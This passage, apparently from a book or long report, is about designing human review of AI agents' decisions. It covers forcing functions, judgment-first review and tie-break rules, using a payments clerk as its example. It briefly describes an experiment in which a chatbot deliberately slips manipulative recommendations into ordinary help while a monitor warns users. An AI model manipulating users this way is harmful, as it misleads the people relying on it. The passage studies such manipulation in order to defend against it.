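In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a chatbot slipped manipulative recommendations into ordinary help. The experiment also tested whether people should have to respond to a warning. A separate program monitored the conversation and, for two groups, displayed a warning when the manipulation occurred. One of these groups also had to respond to the warning in writing.

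Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The plain warning cut this to 53.7%. With the required response, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With 150 people across five groups, the study was too small to show that writing a response does harm, but its results don't support the idea that a warning works better if people have to type something before dismissing it.

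Poonsiriwong and colleagues also briefly describe a less encouraging test by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), which involved psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. By this account, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 participants. The interventions failed most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

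Withholding the recommendation did work on a similar problem. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. With recommendations from a biased system, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

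Flags may have done better than delays because they remove the verdict instead of postponing it, though the two studies differ in other ways and nobody has compared the methods side by side. Flags also have a drawback that this experiment wasn't designed to show. The participants' judgment was unbiased to start with, so it only needed to be left alone. If the AI has information that the reviewer lacks, a presentation that leaves the reviewer's judgment alone will waste that information. At the payments company, the flag "€300 above order; no price change on file" serves the clerk better than "Approve: price rise confirmed", but only because she can work out what to do with it.

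### What a bare pause can explain

Jessica Hullman (2022) wrote on a Columbia University statistics blog that she feels disappointed when she reads that a forcing function has improved decisions. She reasoned that if "all you have to do is interrupt people", they weren't paying attention in the first place, and we learn little from the result about how to help people who are. In her view, the harder problems are those where people do think carefully, but with beliefs that mislead them.

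The psychiatric result may be a case of this. A clinician who trusts the AI's estimate of violence, or already half believes it, can think for another 30 seconds and end up more convinced. The same could happen to a clerk who believes that suppliers' emails are reliable. She needs new information about emails, which a delay doesn't provide.

Hullman still thought it plausible that telling people to stop and think has a large effect compared with other remedies. In a later comment, she suggested using the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline for more elaborate designs, because it shows how much attention alone can achieve. Suppose a vendor sells the company a new screen with colour-coded evidence and a pop-up question, and errors fall by a third. The colours may have contributed nothing to that drop. To find out, the company would need to have some payments reviewed on the old screen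 with a plain 30-second lock, and check whether reviewers make fewer errors on the new one.

By this standard, the meal experiment is less informative than its fame suggests. The wait wasn't detectably worse than the other two designs, so attention alone might explain the whole effect. The comparison of questions by Ghosh and colleagues is more informative, because several groups were interrupted and the results depended on which question they were asked. A group that only waited would still have helped to separate the effect of the question from that of the pause.

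### Who benefits, and who likes it

The psychiatric study measured *need for cognition*, a stable trait that describes how much a person enjoys mental effort that isn't required. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people who score high on this trait benefit more from cognitive forcing and from explanations without a recommendation.

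Part of that evidence comes from the meal experiment, where Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score and concluded that forcing mainly helped the high scorers, though the results are less clear-cut. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29%, and the share of low scorers from 9% to 26%, which is nearly the same gain. The gains differed more on the harder measure, which also required the best replacement. High scorers went from 2% to 11%, and low scorers from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

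High scorers also overrelied more. With ordinary explanations, they followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. Low scorers followed it less because they more often picked some other wrong ingredient, not because they were more critical.

The later studies are consistent with Buçinca's conclusion. De Jong and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition gained more from the explanations. Ghosh and colleagues found that such traits influenced whether people changed their minds about the AI's work, but that overreliance depended more on the choice of question. An employer can change the question more easily than the clerk's personality, so this research is probably best used to check that a new step helps the whole team and not just its keenest members.

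The meal experiment, which researchers often cite for a conflict between what works and what people like, also found a milder conflict on average than its reputation suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with ordinary explanations, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), though no more demanding.

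The stronger evidence is that the more a person liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. This correlation could mean that comfortable designs make people careless, or just that people who trust an AI both like it and follow it. The conflict was clear, though, among people who scored high on need for cognition. They improved the most with forcing but rated it lower than ordinary explanations on both trust and preference, while low scorers didn't mind it.

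Ghosh and colleagues also found that users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although the question about assumptions reduced overreliance more.

But a company can't simply ignore what its staff prefer. Developers have already resisted permission prompts by switching them off, and Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist systems with forcing functions too. They suggest reserving forcing for the small fraction of cases where it is likely to change the decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite research showing that people tune out security warnings more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance.

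### Eighty minutes of waiting

A 30-second delay on each of the 160 medium-risk payments adds up to 80 minutes a week. The company has only 40 spare minutes a week and has already set them aside for random checks of low-risk payments, so it doesn't have time for the delay if the clerk does nothing useful during it.

The clerk should be spending three minutes on each of these payments anyway. If the screen shows the invoice, the order and the supplier's history from the start and hides only the agent's proposal, she can start her normal work during the 30-second delay and take no longer overall. The delay is meant for reviewers who would otherwise finish before it ended, and it slows only them.

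The effects from the meal experiment give a rough idea of what is at stake, although results from photographs of food can't be expected to predict what happens in an accounts office. If the delay stops 0.64 more wrong payments each week, 80 idle minutes a week come to 125 minutes of waiting for each one. The clerk would also hold up eight more correct payments a week, which would take about 40 minutes to sort out at five minutes each. Together, the waiting and sorting out come to nearly 190 minutes per wrong payment stopped if she waits idly, and about 60 if she reads during the delay.

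The company can use the time stamps in its approval log to check whether reviewers read during the 30-second delay or just wait for it to end. This works for payments on which reviewers used to spend a minute or more. If the average time on those payments rises by the full 30 seconds after the change, reviewers are waiting and then working as before. If it hardly rises, they are probably reading during the delay. For payments that used to take four seconds, the log can't show whether reviewers are reading or just waiting.

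Questions should be used more sparingly, because typing an answer always takes time. If each answer takes 20 seconds, asking about all 160 medium-risk payments would take 53 minutes a week. If only 30 of those invoices exceed their orders, asking about just those would take 10 minutes.

The question should come between payments or at the point of approval, not while the clerk is comparing two documents. Brain-imaging research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people disregard warnings much more when they interrupt another task than when they arrive at a quieter moment.

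The question should also call for something that the agent's note can't supply. If the clerk is asked "Why are you approving this?", she can copy "price rise confirmed by supplier" from the note. To answer "Who in this company agreed to the extra €300?", she needs a name, and if she doesn't have one, she has to ask the purchasing manager before the printer is paid.

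## Recording the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's

A question such as "Who agreed to the extra €300?" sends the clerk to look for a fact, but she still answers it with the agent's proposal in front of her. In *judgment-first review*, she works out what the company owes and records the amount before she sees what the agent proposes. (One of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues worked this way.)

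In *advice-first review*, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before recording a judgment. Public bodies usually work this way, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In Catalonia's prisons, for example, a system called RisCanvi rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and an official then confirms or modifies the rating. Officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Changing a rating also requires a second person's approval, so officials may accept ratings as much to avoid extra work as because they trust the system.

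### The procedure

Suppose a maintenance contractor bills the payments company €3,120 for 48 hours of repairs at €65 an hour. The purchase order covers only 40 hours, so the payment is medium-risk. The review then has five steps:

1. The screen shows the invoice, the order, the building manager's timesheet and past payments to the contractor, but not the agent's proposal.
2. The clerk enters the amount she would pay (€2,860), her confidence (80%) and one reason ("timesheet shows 44 hours").
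3. The software locks the entry and stamps it with the time.
4. The screen reveals that the agent proposes paying €3,120, with the note "extra hours confirmed by contractor".
5. The clerk makes the final decision. If it differs from her entry, she records what changed her mind.

In the second step, asking the clerk "Would you pay this?" reveals the agent's answer, because a payment reaches the clerk only if the agent wants to make it. Asking "How much would you pay?" avoids this, because the agent might have proposed the total on the order, the timesheet or the invoice.

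The fields where reviewers record their judgment should start empty. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists estimated the likelihood of various findings in X-rays on a form that started every estimate at 0%. About three quarters of the estimates stayed at 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists were certain that a finding was absent or just hadn't touched the slider.

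Without the lock, the clerk could go back and change €2,860 to €3,120 to avoid explaining the difference. She should correct any typing mistake below the entry, leaving the original in place. The agent also shouldn't receive her entry before it makes its proposal, since a language model given her figure may simply agree with it. *Judge first, then ask*, a training page for people who use AI assistants, similarly advises them to keep their own view out of the prompt.

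### What gives the answer away early

Other parts of the screen can reveal the AI's proposal even when the proposal itself is hidden. If the agent sorts payments by confidence, the clerk can infer its assessment from a payment's place in the queue. A green tick, a red row or an amount already filled in can also give it away. In the X-ray study, red triangles marked the findings the AI had flagged, both next to each finding and in the navigation bar. The researchers had to hide both sets of triangles and the AI's confidence scores until the radiologist had finished a first reading.

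An AI-written summary can also reveal the AI's judgment, and this is harder to notice because the summary looks like evidence. "Contractor worked 48 hours, eight more than planned" presents the disputed number as a fact, and a clerk who reads it may never open the timesheet. The first screen should show the original documents. If they are too long, the software can quote the relevant passages and link to the rest, but somebody should check that it doesn't leave out passages that count against the agent's recommendation.

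The screen can still show facts calculated by fixed rules. "Invoice exceeds order by €520" is a subtraction and doesn't reveal what the agent concluded. But the screen should mark any changes the agent has made to records, because a new account number in the supplier record may be the agent's own conclusion.

Judgment-first review suits payments that the clerk reviews singly. It fits batches poorly because their ranking tells her which rows the software considers suspicious.

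To test whether the first screen leaks the agent's proposal, the company could show a colleague that screen for past payments the agent got wrong and ask what the agent proposed. If the colleague can name the wrong amount, either the screen leaks it or the agent's proposals are predictable. If the agent nearly always proposes the invoice total, the clerk will learn this within a week however the screen is designed, but she would still have to work out her own figure.

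### When the output is too long to write twice

A programmer can't write a rival version of a 500-line program just to compare it with an agent's. What she can record beforehand is what a correct program must do. Suppose she has asked a coding agent for a program that imports supplier bank details from a file. Before opening the code, she might write:

- It rejects account numbers whose check digits don't match.
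- Running it twice on the same file creates no duplicate suppliers.
- It changes nothing outside the supplier table.
- It stops with an error if the file is empty.

She locks the list, opens the program and checks each item. Many programmers write tests before code for much the same reason. Someone who reads the program first will tend to check whether it does what it appears to do, and can easily overlook a missing check on account numbers.

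The same method works for a report or a long plan. Before reading an agent's summary of supplier contracts, a manager could write down the three contracts it must mention and the date of the latest price change she knows of.

The list covers only the errors she thought of in advance, so she should still read the program for other problems. If she asks an AI to draft the list, that AI may overlook the same things as the agent. If the agent sees the list before it starts, it may satisfy the four items and neglect everything else, so she should withhold at least some of the items.

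None of the experiments below tested this variant. Their participants gave a verdict, a probability or a yes-or-no finding, each of which fits in a single field. The results may not carry over to lists of requirements, because a reviewer can keep her list after seeing the AI's work.

### Effects when the AI is wrong and when it is right

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had online workers each predict outcomes for 40 people. One task was to estimate the chance that a criminal defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial, and the other was to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Some workers predicted alone, some saw a statistical model's estimate from the start, and some made a prediction, saw the model's estimate and predicted again. Each of these groups had 112 to 200 people.

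Each prediction received a score from 0 to 1, equal to 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.75.

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment-first, before seeing the model's estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
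| Judgment-first, final | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Judgment-first participants did better than advice-first participants by about 0.01 in both tasks, a statistically significant but very small difference. More surprisingly, the judgment-first group's first predictions, made without seeing the model's estimate for that case, were nearly as good as the advice-first group's final ones. Green and Chen think participants learned from the comparison after each prediction. A clerk could learn from the agent in the same way, but she could also pick up its mistakes.

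Judging first also reduced a racial difference in how far people moved towards the model's estimate. When that estimate was higher than people's own, advice-first participants moved on average 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and 12% for white defendants. This gap of 38 percentage points fell to 7 with judgment-first review. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, because the researchers had each judgment-first participant's initial prediction but had to use the average unaided prediction for advice-first participants. The racial gap was also smaller with judgment-first review on a simpler measure, how far final predictions lay above or below the model's (0.6 points compared with 2.3).

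Two years later, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, ran a similar comparison and found nearly identical performance with either order. Their 531 participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested within three years, with a model's help on 25 of the main cases. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the later one used a much stricter threshold for statistical significance (0.001), which neither of the differences of 0.01 would have met. The model was also right only about 66% of the time, so people had little to gain from using it better.

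Averages like these can hide a gain when the AI is wrong and a loss when it is right. Agudo and colleagues separated these effects in two experiments on judging defendants. Participants read witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and an invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low.

In the first experiment, 150 people judged three defendants, and the AI was wrong about the third. The advice-first group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave a judgment of their own with the rating off the screen. The judgment-first group did the same two steps in reverse order. For the third defendant, 66.2% of the judgment-first group chose the right answer before seeing the AI's rating, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group, who had already seen it.

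But the judgment-first group then saw the AI's wrong rating too, and the number with the right answer fell from 49 of 74 to 32 (43.2%). The advice-first group's accuracy at the equivalent step was 34.2%, and the difference wasn't significant.

Only ten of the 74 people ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which the researchers counted as wrong. When the clerk is unsure, she can do better by holding the payment and phoning the building manager. This experiment may therefore make judgment-first review look less useful than it would be in an office where reviewers can investigate.

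The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. Again, people's judgments were closer to the evidence when they hadn't yet seen the wrong rating. On a scale from 0 (innocent) to 100 (guilty), they rated defendants whose witnesses pointed to innocence at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 among people who had seen the wrong rating. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, nearly the same share was right about all three defendants (31.3% of the judgment-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group).

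*Judge first, then ask* says that people who committed to a view first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong. This is true only of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's rating, but a payments company cares about the decision that releases the money.

In the first experiment, 63.2% of the advice-first group correctly judged both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of the judgment-first group. This gap may overstate the harm of judging first, because the judgment-first group answered before seeing the AI's rating and might have improved afterwards. In the second experiment, the two groups' judgments of such cases didn't differ significantly.

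The X-ray study measured professionals' final decisions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that was right 94% of the time. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions immediately, and eight recorded their own first. The two groups scored 91% and 90% overall, respectively. Fogliato and colleagues also separately analyzed the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, because the answers used for scoring were most reliable there.

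| Share of right answers | AI wrong: judgment-first | AI wrong: advice-first | AI right: judgment-first | AI right: advice-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, first experiment, AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% | 35.1% (both cases) | 63.2% (both cases) |
| Defendants, first experiment, rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% | no figure | no figure |
| Defendants, second experiment, rating on the screen | 31.3% (all three cases) | 29.5% (all three cases) | no figure | no figure |
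| X-rays, final diagnosis | 66% | 62% | 94% | 96% |

The radiologists who judged first were four percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. If the clerk's accuracy changed by the same amounts on the company's 160 medium-risk payments a week, of which four are wrong, she would stop one more wrong payment about every six weeks. She would also delay about three more correct payments a week, or about twenty for each additional wrong payment stopped. This would be worthwhile if each delay meant a five-minute phone call and each wrong payment lost the company hundreds of euros.

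A newer trial may show whether recording their own judgment first still protects people from bad advice once they have learned to trust an AI. Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger registered it in June 2026 as *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry). People with leadership experience work through three business cases. In the first two, one group gets helpful AI advice after answering each case, and the other group gets none. In the third, both groups answer and then read misleading advice to spend another $10 million on a product that a cheaper competitor has already beaten.

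If the first group moves further towards the bad advice, good advice will have made people easier to mislead even when they record their own answer first. The trial can't compare judgment-first with advice-first review, because both groups answer the third case before seeing the advice. It recruited 102 eligible leaders instead of the planned 200, and its registry entry lists no results.

### The recorded judgment as an anchor

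Once the clerk has written down €2,860, she may look for reasons to keep that figure and discount the agent's proposal because it contradicts hers. Judgment-first review would then have replaced one anchor, the agent's proposal, with another, her own figure. When the agent is right and she is wrong, the company would ignore good advice it had paid for.

The X-ray study supports this objection. The eight radiologists who judged first recorded 10,560 findings and changed only 70 of them after seeing the AI's conclusions. They changed their answer in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. Adopting all of its answers would have raised their accuracy from 90% to 94%. They often spent little time looking at the AI's conclusions, and they rated it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the AI's advice first.

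People have several reasons not to revise their first judgment. Fogliato and colleagues mention the sunk cost effect (reluctance to give up something one has put work into), cognitive dissonance (discomfort at holding conflicting views) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). They also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues that linked reversing a decision with more regret, even when the reversal improved the outcome. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much as resuming an interrupted task does. People may also discount advice from software in particular. Green and Chen cite studies in which people preferred their own or another person's judgment to an algorithm's and forgave the algorithm's errors less readily.

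Researchers measure discounting by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. If the clerk enters €2,860, sees the agent's €3,120 and settles on €2,925, she has moved €65 of a possible €260, so the weight is 0.25.

In other experiments, recording an answer first did not keep people from changing it. In the rearrest study, participants who judged first ended up with probability estimates closer to the model's than participants who saw the model's estimate from the start, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing it early anchored people to it. In the experiments on defendants, people gave up their recorded answers too easily, and the number of right answers fell from 49 to 32.

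The form of the answer might explain part of this conflict. In the rearrest study, people moved their probability estimates substantially towards the model's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. A person can move an estimate partway without admitting a mistake, which is harder when the only possible change is from yes to no. The radiologists gave yes-or-no diagnoses, while the people judging defendants had a middle option. But the radiologists were also specialists doing their own job, unlike the other participants, and none of these studies separates the two explanations.

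Some discounting is reasonable. The clerk should give her own figure more weight because she knows that she got €2,860 from a timesheet, while the agent offers only a statement that the contractor confirmed the hours. Following advice isn't always a bias either. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses an experiment in which researchers in effect told participants the AI was 85% accurate, then lowered its real accuracy in the test to 58% by reversing some of its predictions. He is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them.

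The weight the clerk should give the agent therefore depends on which of them is right when they disagree. Suppose her first entry is wrong for 5% of medium-risk payments and the agent's proposal for 2.5%, and that their errors are unrelated. They would disagree about twelve times a week, and the agent would be right about eight times and the clerk about four. If she always kept her own answer, she would make more mistakes than the agent does alone. If she always accepted the agent's, she would approve every wrong payment it proposed, so she has to go back to the documents when they disagree.

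The final screen could make that easier by showing the two amounts side by side, with neither selected, and the question "Which document settles this?" A button labelled "Change my answer" would instead remind her that she is about to contradict herself. These design suggestions are untested. Agudo and colleagues recommend that someone other than the reviewer examine the disagreement.

The objection is strongest when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer and its errors do little harm. In that case, showing the AI's recommendation first, or having no review, may produce better results. The objection is weaker for the payments company's medium tier, where a wrong payment costs far more than a phone call and the clerk has documents she can check.

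### What the log shows about one payment

Under advice-first review, the company's record of the contractor's bill would read "€3,120 approved, 14:06". If an auditor later found that the contractor had worked only 44 hours, this line wouldn't help her work out what went wrong. A judgment-first log narrows it down:

| First entry | Final decision | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| €2,860 | €2,860 | The clerk found the error and kept her answer |
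| €2,860 | €3,120 | She had the right amount and gave it up after reading the agent's note |
| €3,120 | €3,120 | She missed the timesheet before the agent could influence her |

The second and third clerks both approved the wrong amount, but they need different help. The second found the evidence and then trusted a sentence nobody had checked, so the company might stop displaying "confirmed by contractor" unless the note links to a message from the building manager. The third needs a screen that makes the timesheet easier to find, or training in reading it. Hiding the agent's proposal for longer wouldn't have helped her.

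The clerk's reason for changing her answer is also useful. If "agent says supplier confirmed" appears next to ten changes in a month, somebody can check those ten payments. If the company later finds out which payments were right, it can count how often the agent corrected the clerk and how often it misled her over a longer period. Payments on which they agreed may still be wrong, since both may have copied the same wrong total.

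Green and Chen asked participants afterwards how confident they had been, and the more confident people did not reliably perform better in any condition. Among those who judged loans with judgment-first review, the more confident did slightly worse. An entry that a reviewer marks "95% sure" should therefore be checked as carefully as any other.

Managers can also spoil the log by how they use it. A clerk looks worst when the log shows that she had the right answer and then abandoned it. If she expects a reprimand for that, her safest policy is never to change an entry, which makes the anchoring problem worse. The company could agree with its clerks to use changed answers to improve the screen and the agent, and not to count them against anyone.

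### Token entries, borrowed answers and busy days

A clerk who wants to reach the agent's proposal quickly can enter the invoice total, 90% and "matches order". The log then contains a judgment she never made, and the entry looks the same as an honest mistake. In the rearrest study, about 900 of the 1,438 people who started failed an attention check, even though the check told them which answer to give. Half of the assessments by those who passed took ten seconds or less. The participants were online workers with no defendant in front of them, and an employee would probably take more care, but the experiment shows that a required field doesn't by itself make people read.

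As with the pop-up questions, the field should require something the clerk has to look up, such as the hours on the contractor's timesheet. The company can also check a few entries against the documents each week. If the clerk entered 48 hours and the timesheet shows 44, a supervisor can ask her about the difference while she still remembers the payment.

The clerk might instead paste the invoice and the order into a chatbot and enter its answer as her own. The log would then show a person agreeing with an AI, although both answers came from AI systems that had read the same documents, including any false statement in them. *Judge first, then ask* describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference, in which 77 people worked with an assistant that made deliberate errors. Participants who let the errors through pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole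 paragraphs, while those who caught them pasted one to three times a minute and often edited what they had pasted. An entry form could record pasting in the reason field, but it would miss a clerk who retypes the chatbot's answer. Requiring short answers tied to a particular document at least makes checking the document more convenient than asking a chatbot.

Judging first also doesn't help a reviewer who has no basis for a judgment. If the fraudster's account number were already in the supplier record, the log would show the reviewer and the AI giving the same wrong answer.

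Judging first adds little time, at least on ordinary days. In the rearrest study, it added about three and a half minutes over 25 cases, or eight seconds a case. The radiologists averaged just over three minutes per X-ray whether or not they judged first, though those who did were less likely to say that the AI made them faster. An extra eight seconds on each of 160 payments a week would add about 21 minutes.

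At the end of the month, the queue might double to 320 payments with no extra review time, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The clerk will then fill in whatever gets her to the next screen. Requiring entries only for invoices that exceed their orders would be better than accepting worse entries for all 320. The reason she enters can then replace the pop-up question about who agreed to the extra cost.

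## Settling disagreements between reviewer and AI

Judgment-first review leaves the company with two answers, the clerk's €2,860 for the contractor's repairs and the agent's €3,120. It then needs a rule for what happens next, and there are three main candidates:

- Under the *advice rule*, the clerk sees the agent's proposal and makes the final decision herself.
- Under the *tie-break rule*, a colleague who has seen neither answer works out the amount from the documents, and the company pays whichever amount the colleague's answer matches.
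- Under the *blocking rule*, the payment stops as soon as the two answers differ, and stays stopped until somebody finds out which is right.

Under all three rules, the company releases the payment when the clerk and the agent agree, so an error they both made goes uncaught. Most research on these rules assumes yes-or-no answers, but a colleague who works out an amount may arrive at €2,990, which matches neither the clerk's answer nor the agent's. The company should then hold the payment.

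### Ten datasets recombined

Researchers call the tie-break rule the *hybrid confirmation tree*. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared it with the advice rule on ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people about 3,220 cases.

The researchers simulated the tie-break rule; nobody in these studies worked under it. Each dataset included judgments from people who had no AI advice. For each case, the researchers applied the rule to the AI's answer and the judgments of every possible pair of these people. They then compared the results with the decisions people made after seeing the advice.

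The tie-break rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the rule needed a second person in 22% of cases (judging whether book reviews were positive) to 49% (spotting fake hotel reviews). A supplementary table gives a lower minimum of 20%, for experts looking at colonoscopy videos.

Explaining the advice didn't usually close the gap. The tie-break rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about the same in two, and worse in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people without AI were right 51.1% of the time, so a tie-breaker was little better than a coin toss.

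The tie-breaker's skill mattered in the other datasets too. Berger and colleagues sorted people in five of the studies into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke ties, low performers did 17 points better than with AI advice, and even high performers did 5.6 points better. When a low performer broke ties, high performers did 2.9 points worse. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, a company can give that job to its most experienced person without taking up much of her time.

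Recombining old judgments can't show how people would behave if they knew the rule. A tie-breaker at the payments company would know that every payment sent to her was in dispute, and might look harder for a fault. The clerk might take less care because a colleague will settle the doubtful cases. The company could hide which payments are in dispute by also sending her a few that aren't, although nobody has tested whether this helps.

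### What happens when the AI is wrong

The tie-break rule beat the advice rule by 10.4 points when the AI was right but did 11.89 points worse when the AI was wrong. It still did better on average because the AI was usually right. A company that employs reviewers to catch the AI's errors should care most about the 11.89-point loss.

When the AI was right, an independent tie-breaker sided with it in 71% of disagreements, while people who received its advice did so in 34%. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, while people who received its advice did so in 80%. Both figures for people who received advice reflect their habit of keeping their own answers.

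Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of each rule. Let *p* be the probability that a person working alone is right and *q* the probability that the AI is right. Let *h* be the share of right opposing advice that people adopt, and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice:

tie-break accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

advice accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*

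Each formula adds up the ways of reaching a right decision. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that when the AI disagrees with them, people adopt its advice 34% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong.

| How the decision comes out right | Tie-break | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% |
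| Person right, AI wrong | 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 11.25% | 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 12% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 15% | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.34 = 6.8% |
| Total | 86.3% | 78.8% |

The AI is wrong in 20% of cases. In those cases, the tie-break rule gives the right answer 56% of the time (11.25 ÷ 20) and the advice rule 60% (12 ÷ 20).

That four-point gap is much smaller than the one in the data, because the formula assumes that a tie-breaker has a 75% chance of being right on every case. Real tie-breakers did much worse on the cases that the AI got wrong. With the measured rates of 71% and 47%, the tie-break rule's accuracy on those cases drops from 56% to 35%, its overall accuracy drops to 81.3%, and its lead over the advice rule shrinks from about 7.5 points to 2.5.

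These uptake rates are partly estimates. In six of the datasets, the researchers could see whether each person changed their answer. In the other four, they inferred the rates by comparing people who had advice with a separate group who didn't.

The tie-break rule requires fewer people than a majority vote. In the worked example, the person and the AI disagree in 35% of cases, so an average decision takes 1.35 people. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only if the first two disagree, would take 2.375 people and be right 84.4% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in six datasets. The tie-break rule beat the three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

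### The three rules on 160 payments

In most of those datasets, the AI could answer yes or no. The payments agent's answer is always "pay", because the clerk sees only payments it has proposed. The tie-break rule therefore stops a payment only if both the clerk and her colleague object.

Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s. Sah and Stiglitz called an organisation a *hierarchy* if everyone must approve a proposal and a *polyarchy* if one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones. If the agent always approves, the tie-break rule makes the clerk and her colleague a polyarchy. The blocking rule makes the clerk and the agent a hierarchy.

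Suppose every reviewer is 95% accurate, on sound and wrong payments alike, and their errors are independent. Of the 160 medium-risk payments each week, four are wrong. On average, the clerk objects to 3.8 of those and mistakenly objects to 7.8 of the 156 sound ones. The rules differ in how these 11.6 objections are handled.

Under the blocking rule, all of the clerk's objections stand, so only the 0.2 wrong payments that she missed go out. Under the tie-break rule, a colleague reviews the roughly 12 payments that the clerk objected to. The colleague clears nearly all of the sound ones but also 5% of the 3.8 wrong ones, so another 0.19 wrong payments go out on top of the 0.2 that the clerk missed. Under the advice rule, the clerk drops some of her objections once she sees the proposal. The table assumes the same uptake rates as the worked example above.

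| Rule | Wrong payments sent per week | Sound payments stopped per week | Second reviews per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.96 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Tie-break | 0.39 | 0.39 | 11.6 |
| Blocking | 0.20 | 7.8 | 0 |

The tie-break rule takes about as much time as the blocking rule, which lets through half as many wrong payments. Under the tie-break rule, the colleague's reviews take 35 minutes a week at three minutes each. Two people then object to four payments, and a five-minute call about each adds 20 minutes, for a total of 55. The blocking rule requires 11.6 calls a week, which take 58 minutes.

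This works because a phone call can settle what the contractor is owed. No call can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, so a third opinion is more useful there. The company could therefore block cases where the facts are disputed and use a tie-breaker for matters of judgment, such as whether a half-finished repair deserves payment.

Blocking also delays payments to suppliers. Each week, it stops 7.4 more sound payments than the tie-break rule and 0.19 more wrong ones, or 39 delays for each extra error caught. It is worth using if a wrong payment costs more than 39 times as much as a delay, or more than €390 if a delay costs €10.

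Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove the general rule that the worse a wrong acceptance is compared with a wrong rejection, the more approvals an organisation should require. They also tested the rule on votes by 28 language models, which accepted or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trivia questions. A simple majority produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the number of required approvals according to the harm from each kind of mistake reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for errors that the models shared reduced it to 50.77. A company that has no data on shared errors can therefore still reduce its losses considerably by basing its rule on the harm from each kind of mistake.

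### Errors that the agent and the reviewers share

Payments the agent gets wrong are usually harder for the clerk to judge too, because an ambiguous invoice line or a forged supporting email can mislead both of them. The payment figures don't account for this.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software that AI models write and test, gives a formula for errors that get past two checks:

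escape rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

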